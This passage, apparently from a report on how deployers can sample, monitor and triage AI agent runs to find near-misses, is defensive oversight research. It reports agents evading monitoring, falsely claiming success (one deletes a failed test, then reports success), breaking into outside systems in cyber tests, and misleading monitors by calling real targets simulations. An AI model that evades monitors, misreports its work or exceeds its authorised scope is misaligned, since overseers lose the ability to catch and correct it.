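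Nobody knows how likely a given near-miss is to lead to a complaint, so staff cannot weight complaints to estimate the overall rate of near-misses. Complaints might fall because there are fewer near-misses or because the company moved the feedback button. Workshop participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. An organisation that relies on complaints is especially prone to it. A complaint is still worth following up, because other runs of the same task may contain near-misses that nobody noticed.

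### Many runs of one faulty task

The 45,000 scheduled runs in the organisation's coverage account might come from 30 jobs that each run 1,500 times a month. If one job's instructions point to the wrong directory, the same near-miss can occur hundreds of times. Runs of that job are not independent, so once staff know that one went wrong, they should expect others to have gone wrong too.

A simple random sample copes with this when the staff only want to describe one month's runs. Each near-miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection whether the 200 come from 200 tasks or from one. The trouble begins when staff read in batches because it is convenient, for example by picking 20 tasks and reading 50 runs of each. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

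1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each batch and ρ (rho) measures how alike the runs in a batch are, from 0 for no more alike than any other runs to 1 for identical. With batches of 50 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 reads are then worth about 170 independent ones, and a clean result allows roughly 18,000 near-misses a month instead of 3,000.

Because near-misses can cluster in one job, three found among the high-stakes runs could come from three separate weaknesses or from the same broken job. Staff should therefore count distinct faults as well as near-misses. Finding no near-misses one month is weak evidence about the next if somebody can add a faulty job that runs 1,500 times. The sample sizes that Mohl and colleagues give assume independent transcripts, so they are a rough guide for an organisation whose agents mostly repeat a few tasks.

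Repetition does have one advantage: reading a few runs of each job can reveal the jobs that often go wrong. Reading five random runs from each of the 30 jobs takes 150 reads. If a job goes wrong in half its runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of its five will show the problem. If it goes wrong in a tenth of its runs, the chance falls to 41%.

### Keeping a random share

The organisation can combine these methods by making the triggered runs a separate group. It could read 600 of the 4,096 high-stakes runs with a refusal, 200 of the other 45,904 high-stakes runs, and 200 of the 950,000 ordinary ones. On average this plan finds about 14 near-misses, compared with 0.2 for random reading. The staff can also estimate the total number of near-misses, because every run belongs to exactly one group and has a known chance of selection, provided they choose at random within each group. If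 they picked the 600 most interesting of the 4,096 instead, the weights would no longer be valid for estimating the total.

The 200 ordinary runs are worth reading each month, even though at the true rate the staff would find a near-miss there only about once in ten years. If nobody read them, near-misses in 95% of the organisation's runs would have no chance of selection, and reading other runs could not put an upper limit on their number. The limit is weak in any one month and improves slowly. After a year and 2,400 reads without a near-miss, it falls from 14,250 near-misses a month to about 1,200, provided that the rate has stayed roughly the same. A new model or set of tools could change the rate, and then the count should start again.

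Reading randomly chosen runs also shows staff problems they hadn't thought to look for. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop on websites, the researchers drew 200 runs at random. One researcher read some of these runs without a fixed list of problems and noted wherever the agent departed from the user's request. The researchers then drew up a list of behaviours to record, such as an agent adding a priority that the user never mentioned, and tested the recurring ones with targeted analyses. A deployer could do the same with its random share and use any unexpected problems to add triggers or entries in the risk score.

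The random runs need the same careful reading as the rest, which is hard when readers expect to find nothing. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes a partial solution from another field. The researchers wanted a person to check what an AI agent had found when it searched a large collection of web pages for defects. They mixed 40 random pages with 318 chosen ones, shuffled them, and removed any sign of why each page was there. The random pages showed the ordinary defect rate, which the researchers could compare with the rate among the agent's choices. Readers will be able to tell why a transcript containing a refusal was chosen, but staff can still hide the risk scores and group labels until the reader has reached a decision.

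## Screening every run with automated monitors

With well-chosen groups and triggers, the invented organisation's staff can find about 14 of the month's 200 near-misses by reading 1,000 runs. An automated monitor can check all 1,000,000 runs and pick out those most worth a person's time. How much this helps depends on how many near-misses the monitor fails to flag and how many harmless runs it flags.

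### From a million runs to a reading list

Monitoring pipelines usually apply checks that need little compute to every run and save those that need more compute for runs that look suspicious. Such a pipeline might handle the attempted deletion of the production database as follows.

Fixed rules run first. One rule might flag any run in which an agent tried to delete files outside its working folder, which would catch the database case. Rules take almost no computing power and behave predictably, but somebody has to think of each one in advance. Rules that exempt actions from later checks need more care. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a classifier check, because reading changes nothing and version control lets users review the edits. These exemptions keep a coding tool fast, but a pipeline that checks runs afterwards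 has less need for speed, so its rules can add runs to the list without ruling any out.

A classifier that needs little compute can then score every run, including those that match no rule. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared how well a small statistical model and an AI judge found runs in which an agent wrongly claimed success. When each could flag 5% of the runs, the small model found 51% of the false claims and the judge found 6%, barely more than a random 5% of runs would contain. The small model took about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds. Scoring 1,000,000 runs one after another would therefore take the small model about 20 minutes and the judge about 46 days. Each method also caught false claims that the other missed, so there is a case for using both.

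These results may not apply to near-misses. When the small model flagged 10% of the runs, half of its flags were correct, so at least 5% of the runs contained a false claim. That is 250 times the rate of near-misses in the invented organisation. Such a model also learns from labelled examples, and an organisation that has found only a few near-misses has little to train it on.

Next, a stronger AI model reads the suspicious transcripts, with instructions on what to look for. In the database case, the transcript would include the request to free disk space, the listing of directories, the deletion command and the refusal. The model then gives the run a score, perhaps from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to contain a near-miss. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier work on how to set up such a model, which found that asking it to reason before scoring works better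 than asking for a score alone. Whether the monitor reads the transcript whole, in sequence or in layers can matter more than how much information it has about the threat. Recall also varied widely among fourteen openly available models built to detect harmful content, and the larger ones were no better. A deployer therefore has to test candidate models on its own runs.

Monitors can miss more attacks when transcripts are long. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a monitor caught 87% of the attacks in a small set of hard test cases. When the testers put 200,000 tokens of harmless work before each attack, it caught 63%, and when they added another 200,000 tokens afterwards, it caught 32%. Anthropic's actual pipeline reduces this problem by running the monitor many times within each transcript.

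The pipeline flags every run whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. This usually leaves too many flags for people to read, so a further filter removes common kinds of false alarm and another tool summarises the rest. At Anthropic in April 2026, the filter discarded 95% of the flags it received. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People read about 50 of these, or about one in 2,000. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a similar pipeline at an unnamed AI lab, where people also review only tens of cases a week, sometimes about 30 minutes after the agent finishes.

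Because so few flags reach a person, the filter matters as much as the monitor. Anthropic's monitor flagged two incidents in which an agent accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the later stage concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage. A company looking for near-misses needs a filter that keeps accidents, because most near-misses will look like accidents. It also needs to test the whole pipeline. When Anthropic hid five transcripts from an internal attack exercise in a day's traffic, its filter and summariser surfaced four. Five transcripts are too few to establish a rate, but GovAI wants companies to publish this kind of result, because the share of attacks a monitor flags doesn't show how many a person sees.

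### Why most flags are false alarms

A monitor's recall is the share of real near-misses that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Staff who work through the flags will mostly notice a third figure, precision, which is the share of flagged runs that contain a real near-miss. If p is the share of all runs that contain a near-miss, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

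precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The fraction divides the number of near-misses the monitor flags by the total number of runs it flags. In the hypothetical organisation, harmless runs outnumber near-misses by about 5,000 to 1, so even a small f fills the list of flagged runs with false alarms. The table compares two possible monitors.

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
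| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Near-misses flagged | 160 | 120 |
| Harmless runs flagged | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| All flags | about 10,160 | about 1,120 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 11% |
| Near-misses found in 1,000 reads | about 16 | about 107 |

The sensitive monitor flags 40 more near-misses than the strict one, but the staff can read only a tenth of the runs it flags. If they choose those runs at random, they find about 16 near-misses, hardly more than they found without a monitor. With the strict monitor, they find almost seven times as many. The sensitive monitor becomes the better choice only if they can read more than about 7,600 flagged runs a month.

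The strict monitor could be the sensitive one followed by a filter. Suppose the filter keeps 75% of the real near-misses it receives and 10% of the false alarms. Overall recall is then 80% × 75%, or 60%, and the overall false-positive rate is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%. The slower second stage of Anthropic's auto mode likewise greatly reduces mistaken blocks but raises the share of real overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%.

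Sorting runs by stakes helps even more. In the invented organisation, 160 of the 200 near-misses occur in 50,000 high-stakes runs. The sensitive monitor would flag about 626 of those runs, 128 of them correctly, so precision rises from 1.6% to 20%. The staff could read all 626 and have time for 374 other runs. This assumes that the monitor's error rates are the same in both groups, but a real monitor may well raise more false alarms around production systems. Still, the calculation is a reason to accept more false alarms where near-misses are most common.

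Staff can set the threshold to fit the time they have for reading. After setting aside time for the random share, they sort a typical month's runs by score and lower the threshold until the flagged runs fill the remaining hours. They should then leave the threshold alone for a while. If they instead read the 800 highest-scoring runs every month, the number of flags will stay the same even when near-misses become more common, and they may not notice the increase.

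A threshold that suits one purpose can be far too high for another. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's internal monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, and none at the highest level, across tens of millions of coding runs in five months. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate attacks on the system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* puts the share of runs that went to people at between 0.001% and 0.01%. In the invented organisation that would be 10 to 100 runs a month, so even if every alert were correct, staff would learn of at most half the near-misses. OpenAI's highest level is meant for rare and serious misalignment, such as scheming, so a low count of those alerts is little evidence of how often ordinary accidents happen. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) repeatedly adjusted a monitor to reduce its false alarms about cheating, so it treats the resulting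 counts as lower bounds.

A low false-positive rate per action can still produce false alarms in many runs, because every check is another chance of one. With 20 checked actions in each run, auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% per tool call means that almost 8% of harmless runs contain a mistaken block. To flag only 0.1% of harmless runs, a monitor that checks each of 20 actions needs a false-positive rate of at most about 0.005% per action. Checking a long transcript in many short pieces increases the chance of a false alarm in the same way.

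A single-number score can hide all of this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, multiplies a monitor's recall by the share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone. The sensitive monitor would score 0.79 and the strict one 0.60. This score may be a fair way to compare how easily monitors can read different models, but a deployer who used it to choose between these two monitors would pick the sensitive one and find far fewer near-misses.

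### How often agents misbehave in real coding sessions

All these results depend on the invented rate of 200 near-misses per million runs, and few rates from real work have been published. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), released by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026, provides some of them. Zhang looked for two behaviours in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. An agent oversells its success when it makes overconfident, misleading or false claims about its work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. It evades monitoring when it weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted.

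An AI judge read each transcript against detailed written criteria. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, drafted the criteria from a plain description and annotated examples, and the team reviewed them and rewrote parts by hand. The judge decided whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. To count as severe, a case had to be blatant and persistent, show evidence of malicious intent, or have serious consequences, such as destruction that is hard to reverse or unreviewed code going straight into production.

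The rates differed sharply between the study's two sources of sessions. In SWE-chat, a public collection, the judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In sessions from Transluce's own work with coding agents, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The study's headline rate of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions. Across both collections, each rate is about 1%.

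Mistakes by the judge probably don't explain most of the 2%, because a judge that often marked harmless sessions as severe would also have done so in Transluce's own sessions, where the figures were low. The study can't explain the gap between the collections, which may differ in their users, tasks and models. Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

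These are not near-miss rates, because many oversold tasks could never have caused harm and some of the unreviewed code in production may have caused an incident. But if only one in twenty of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat was a near-miss, there would be about 950 near-misses per million sessions, almost five times the invented rate. Transluce's own sessions fit the invented rate well, since at that rate about 3,700 sessions would contain 0.7 near-misses on average.

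A deployer shouldn't rely on a near-miss rate or a monitor's precision figure measured on someone else's agents. If 2% of runs contained the behaviour of interest, about 62% of the sensitive monitor's flags would be correct. At the invented organisation, where the behaviour is rarer, about 1.6% are.

### Live blocking and checking afterwards

A monitor can check an action before the agent carries it out or read the run after it ends. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives three factors that make live checks more necessary: high stakes, irreversible actions, and agents that have wide freedom to choose tools or can remember earlier sessions. Deleting a production database involves at least the first two, and a monitor that read the transcript afterward could only help with the recovery.

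Live blocking has to work quickly and without information about what the agent will do next. Its mistakes also interrupt work, although good design can reduce the disruption. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the task if no user is present. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, one of its customers, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

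Anthropic has some evidence that this prevents harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

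Published error rates for auto mode vary greatly with the test, as the table shows. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, supplied one set of attacks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises another test, which used deliberately borderline cases where an agent could easily stray from a permitted target to a forbidden one beside it. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests.

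| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 83% | 0.4% |
| Made-up attempts to send private data out | 94% | – |
| Dangerous commands planted in a study of human testers | 89% | – |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 93% | – |
| Deliberately borderline actions | 19% | 20% |

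The borderline cases are probably a poor guide to an average day, but near-misses often resemble them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among its employees' overeager actions, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. "Free some disk space" is just as vague. Changing the classifier's instructions didn't solve the problem without unacceptable drawbacks, but giving it more information about the surroundings did help against Apollo's attacks. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it was given details such as whether a code repository was public, and after other improvements. In the database case, the most useful information would be the directory's contents.

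After-the-fact monitoring can use the whole run, and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Unlike live blocking, it can find a near-miss in which every defence failed and luck prevented the harm. An organisation with dangerous tools needs live blocking to prevent incidents and after-the-fact monitoring to find what the blocking missed. AISI had to add live blocking after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests until it could monitor them as they ran.

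### What reading the reasoning adds

Some monitors see only an agent's actions, and others also see its written reasoning. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) compared the two by giving agents an ordinary software task and a second task to carry out without alerting the monitor, such as copying a phrase into a file or installing a package with a known security hole. When the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, monitors that saw only its actions and outputs caught 52% of the successful attempts on average, and those that also saw its reasoning caught 80%.

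The experiment used only six main tasks and nine hidden ones, and its agents were trying to conceal something, unlike an agent clearing disk space. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs. At that rate, the invented organisation would get about 50,000 false alarms a month. Staff who read 1,000 of the flagged runs would find about three near-misses if the monitor could see the agents' reasoning and two if it couldn't. The organisation would need a much higher threshold, and METR's averages don't show how much seeing the reasoning would help at that level.

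In the transcripts, monitors generally detected when an agent did something unrelated to its task, but often didn't rate it as suspicious enough to flag. When an agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security weaknesses, one monitor treated this as possibly part of the assigned work. Even strong monitors struggled when the agent could do most of the hidden task in its reasoning and then write down a short answer. Access to the agent's reasoning made less difference when the agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that reasoning, or because monitors caught that model so often anyway. If the summaries were the cause, deployers who receive only paraphrased reasoning will also gain less from it.

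Anthropic made the opposite choice for auto mode. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tool results. If an agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, a classifier that read this might accept the claim. Leaving out tool results also keeps hostile instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a piece of information, such as the name of the job it is about to cancel.

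In September 2026 Anthropic reported how its monitors would have handled three of the incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its newest live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them to detect escapes from test environments, so the result doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar problem. A separate set of classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would also have blocked all three runs. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have stopped a harmless exercise just as quickly, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they flag so much.

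Auto mode would have stopped two of the three runs. It would have denied 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually similar to a normal hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow.

The after-the-fact monitor did read reasoning, but the reasoning could mislead it. It would have caught the other two incidents but probably not the one involving Mythos 5, where it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of the actions. But the monitor flagged the internal research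 model's run because that model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. Without that reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the run.

Three incidents are too few to show how often reasoning helps or misleads a monitor, but they are a strong argument for checking a run both with and without the reasoning. Doing both would also help with ordinary near-misses, because an agent that sincerely believes a directory is an old backup will say so, and a monitor may believe it too. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research on a related weakness, in which monitoring fails because the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. Flagging a run when either check finds a problem would catch more problems but could nearly double the false alarms. A less demanding option is to use both checks only on high-stakes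 runs and to look first at those whose scores rise sharply when the reasoning is removed.

Monitors may also become less effective as agents improve. METR found that more capable agents were better at completing hidden tasks unnoticed, though more capable monitors were also better at catching them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that let AISI's researchers monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), explains that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they evaded a monitor more often than earlier models did when it saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. A monitor's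 recall is therefore specific to the agent it was measured on, and a deployer that switches to a new model should measure it again.

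## Sorting flagged runs and deciding what each one was

The sensitive monitor flags about 10,160 of the invented organisation's runs a month. Nearly all are false alarms, and staff can read only 1,000. Much of triage is therefore deciding which nine in ten to leave unread.

The problem tends to get worse as agents do more work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that in February 2026 the monitor on its internal coding agents raised about 10,000 flags a week, and a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts, along with machine-written summaries of others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* gives later figures of 100,000 flags and 50 reads, which cover more kinds of work. Between the two reports, the share of flagged transcripts that a person read fell from about one in 500 to one in 2,000.

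### Merging and grouping

A monitor may flag several commands in one run, or flag the same command twice because it checked the run both with and without the agent's reasoning. Staff should first use the run identifier to merge these flags into a single case, and attach the transcripts of any sub-agents. The case should keep the time of every flag, because twelve flags in one run may mean that the agent kept trying. The organisation has already merged its duplicates, since its figure of 10,160 is a count of flagged runs.

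Staff next group cases that probably have the same cause. For example, a scheduled job that deletes its own temporary files might set off the deletion rule every night. Staff can read a few of those runs, confirm the cause and deal with the rest together by changing either the job or the rule.

When Anthropic searched contractor chats that had run without its biological-weapons filters, it sorted the flagged transcripts by origin. A model had flagged 1,197 as high risk. The Next Web reports that 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Sorting by origin cut the list by 95%, but a transcript from a familiar source can still be harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Sorting by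 origin would have removed that person's chats from the list along with the legitimate red-teaming.

A group can also hide a near-miss by accident. Suppose the nightly job raises 300 flags in a month, and one night somebody left live data in its folder. Staff who read three of the 300 at random have a 1% chance of opening that run, so they should also compare the logged facts for the whole group, such as folder sizes and account names, and read any run that stands out. They should record the rest as unread members of the group, not as false alarms, so that they can reopen them all if the supposed cause turns out to be wrong.

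### Ranking by harm and closeness

Staff can rank the remaining cases by how bad the harm would have been and how close the agent came to causing it. They should judge the harm as though every defence had failed. Otherwise a good backup would lower the rank of the attempted deletion of the production database twice, once for harm and once for closeness.

Closeness depends on what still stood between the action and the harm. The grid below gives a suggested deadline for a person to read each kind of case and, in some cells, a first step. An organisation would set its own deadlines.

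| Harm if every defence had failed | At least two defences in the way | One defence in the way | Only luck in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and easy to undo | No limit; count it | One month | One week; add a defence |
| Serious, such as a day's lost work for a team | One week | Two days | Same day |
| Severe or irreversible, such as the loss of all customer orders | Two days; test the defences | Same day; add a second defence | One hour; stop similar agents |

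The refused database deletion belongs in the bottom left cell if the company also had a recent backup that it knew how to restore. Suppose another agent, asked to try out a mailing tool, sends "test, please ignore" to a customer list that happens to be empty. That case belongs in the top right cell, because the harm would have been slight but nothing was in place to prevent it.

If staff scored harm and closeness from 1 to 3 and multiplied them, both cases would score 3, yet they call for different responses. After the refused deletion, staff should check that every server holding important data has the same protection, and test the backup by restoring it once. Somebody senior should also know that an agent tried to delete the database, since the next attempt may happen on a server without that protection. After the stray email, whoever runs the mailing tool can make the fix without involving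 senior staff. They should add a confirmation step soon, because the next list may include customers and the next message may contain something private.

Staff don't know the right cell before they read a run, but they can make a first guess from its log. The agent's tools and permissions indicate how much harm it could have done, and a refusal shows that at least one defence worked. If the log doesn't show what stopped an action, staff should assume that nothing did. Whoever reads the run can correct the rating later.

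### Ten thousand flags and a thousand reads

The number of near-misses the organisation finds depends heavily on how staff choose their 1,000 runs from the 10,160. For simplicity, the comparison below assumes that all 1,000 are flagged runs. It also relies on a few more invented assumptions.

Suppose that 8,000 of the false alarms come from 100 repeated causes, with no near-misses mixed in. Staff who work by group read three runs from each cause and then 700 of the other 2,160 flagged runs. Staff who work by score start with the runs that the monitor rated most suspicious. Suppose the 1,120 highest-rated runs are the ones that the strict monitor would have flagged, 120 of them correctly. Staff who work by stakes first read all 626 flagged runs in the high-stakes group, which contain 128 near-misses.

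| How staff choose 1,000 flagged runs | Near-misses read, on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 16 |
| By group, then at random | 52 |
| By score | 107 |
| By stakes, then by score | 137 |
| By stakes, then by score, with 200 at random | 133 |

Reading by stakes does best mainly because 80% of this organisation's near-misses occur in 5% of its runs. An organisation that knows less about where harm could happen would gain less from it. Reading by score works well unless the monitor is wrong about a whole class of runs, such as those in which the agent's reasoning leads the monitor to rate a dangerous action as safe. Those runs end up at the bottom of the list. Grouping finds the fewest near-misses of the three, but it saves time whichever order staff use. If four-fifths of the high-stakes false alarms also had repeated causes, staff could deal with about 400 of them after reading only a few.

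In the last row, staff set aside 200 reads for runs drawn at random from the flagged runs that the ranking would have left unread. They find about four fewer near-misses a month this way, but they can check the ranking. If the ranking works as intended, they should find about seven near-misses a year in the random reads. If a wrong entry in the list of production servers sent half of the high-stakes near-misses to the bottom of the ranking, they would find more than 20. Finding near-misses in runs that the monitor never flagged requires a separate sample.

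Anthropic has done something similar with the Claude models that grade and monitor its training. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by random sampling, text searches and other methods that didn't depend on a model's score. They found few important misses by the models.

A near-miss found in the random share also deserves more attention than it may seem to. Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. That makes sense for a team mainly worried about catastrophe, but when people read so few runs, a failure they have seen only once may not be rare. In the example, each near-miss in the random share represents about 47 near-misses among the flagged runs that the ranking left out.

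Giving every flag a quick look may work less well than choosing which ones people review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when every action gets the same depth of review, agents can increase their output until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the check. It cites an experiment in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more misbehaviour than blanket oversight did, at the same false-positive rate of 1%. Its agents were misbehaving covertly in an artificial setting, so the figure may not apply to ordinary accidents.

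### Reading and classifying

A reader should start with the instruction, then read the raw transcript around the flagged action and whatever the agent did next. Summaries help staff decide what to open. At Anthropic in April 2026, a summarising tool showed a researcher about 30 a week. But a summary can leave out the one line that matters, and one that says "the agent removed an old backup" may only be repeating the agent's own account. Analysis done with AI help has the same weakness. When METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as "often-unreliable". Nobody should close a high-stakes case based on a summary alone.

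The reader then decides whether the run contained an incident, a near-miss, an ordinary error, a harmless refusal or a planned test. Recognising a near-miss may require calling the person who looks after the server. Readers also need to be able to answer "unclear", because without that option a busy reader will probably dismiss a run they have doubts about.

It helps to record what happened separately from why. In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that the systems they attacked were simulated. It then re-ran the models with altered evidence and examined their internal activity. The facts of the break-ins hadn't changed, but in September Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly, and that it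 shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. In the database case, a reader can record now that an agent tried to delete live data and leave the agent's reason open.

Asking the agent about its own run is an unreliable way to classify it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to attack its target, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not have permission.

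### Escalating a case and stopping a live agent

A reader who confirms a near-miss should pass it to a named person who can change the relevant tool, permission or instruction. If nobody has read a case by its time limit, it should go to a manager automatically. An unread case should never close by itself, because a backlog would then look like a run of false alarms. Shorter delays matter most for actions that are hard to reverse. The news site AINews reports that OpenAI expects substantially greater security benefits as its review time shrinks, and plans eventually to add live blocking.

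Some agents will still be working when a person opens the run. That person should stop the agent before investigating if its next action could do irreversible harm, if it is looking for another way to do something that a check has blocked, or if it has gone outside the systems its task covers. Whoever is on duty should be able to do this without asking permission, because a mistaken stop usually loses only some work. Restarting the agent can wait for the person who owns the task. Similarly, Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking skills to give a monitor the scope of the exercise, and to have it alert a person and end the exercise if a run goes outside that scope.

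Blocking one action at a time may not be enough. When Anthropic re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points where auto mode would have blocked it, the model often tried something similar and was blocked again, but Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target after a block. These experiments were limited, but they are a reason to stop the whole run after repeated attempts.

The stop also has to work. In one of the break-ins, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer do the task, and tried to stop. A fault in the test software kept the run going. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it also broke into another organisation's systems. Staff should test the stop on a harmless run and check that it reaches any sub-agents. They also need to save the agent's state at the moment it stopped,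 so that the reviewer can see what it was about to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends linking this saved state to the flag.

### Wrongly dismissed flags

A correct flag does no good if a reviewer dismisses it, and Anthropic found that this had happened in its own training. Its models practise on tasks called training environments, and a flawed environment can teach a model to cheat. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that a monitor flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, and flawed ones stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened. Judging an agent's run is a different task, but reviewers face much the same pressure, because they have a long queue and must decide whether to believe a monitor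 that is often wrong.

Anthropic responds by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. For agent runs, one useful criterion is that the reason for closing a case must be a fact another person can check. A reviewer could write "The directory held only log files, according to the listing saved with the refusal," but not just "known false positive."

Software dismisses far more flags than people do. In February Anthropic had not evaluated the model that filtered out common false alarms. By April it had run one simple test of its filtering and summarising stage, the one with five hidden transcripts, and only for flags from one of its two monitors. It also regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall. A small change meant to remove one kind of false alarm could therefore hide a whole class of near-misses, and staff would notice only a shorter queue. Before a new filter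 goes live, staff can run it on past near-misses to check whether it drops any. They can also include filtered flags in the random share. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to examine this part of the process too, including whether staff escalate and review flags properly.

Even good criteria don't help much if readers stop paying attention. Hospitals and security teams use the term "alert fatigue" for the way people grow careless after too many false alarms. Anthropic saw signs of this when Claude Code users approved commands. Their review appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks this is probably because almost none of the commands people review are malicious. Triage staff may do better because they are looking for trouble, but most of what they read will also be harmless. Someone who read 50 of the organisation's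 flagged runs a day at random would find no near-misses on about 45% of days. The same person reading the high-stakes flags instead would find about ten a day. Ranking by stakes may therefore keep readers alert as well as help them find more near-misses.

Careful readers also disagree. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that sorted readings from remotely monitored patients by urgency. In 17 cases, the agent's rating was at least two levels above that of most human raters, and two physicians independently regraded them. One physician found the agent's rating justified in 7 cases and sided with the original human majority in only 2. The other found it justified in 11 and sided with the majority in only 1, so the physicians differed on at least four cases. These were the most serious disputes among 467 readings, and doctors would presumably agree more often about the rest. Still,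 a flag that a monitor raises and a person dismisses is the same kind of dispute, and the first person's answer shouldn't always settle it.

Some agreement rates are much higher. According to WaveSpeed's company blog, security experts who checked 198 software flaw reports written by an Anthropic model agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. But the experts were checking ratings the model had already given, which may have influenced their own.

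For this reason, a second person should read a sample of the dismissed runs without seeing the first reader's decision. The sample can be small if it comes from the high-stakes group. If the organisation's readers wrongly dismissed a tenth of the near-misses they read in that group, about 13 of the 511 high-stakes runs they dismiss each month would be real near-misses, and a second reading of 50 would include about one of them. When the two readers disagree, a third person should decide, and the team should add the case and the reason for the decision to its written criteria.

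## Estimating how many near-misses were missed

A second reading of dismissed runs can recover near-misses that reached a reviewer, but many never do, because the monitor doesn't flag them or a filter discards them. An organisation can estimate how many it missed by reading a sample of unflagged runs, by planting made-up cases and counting how many the review process catches, or by comparing what two separate sources find. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail without anyone noticing.

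### Reading what the monitor didn't flag

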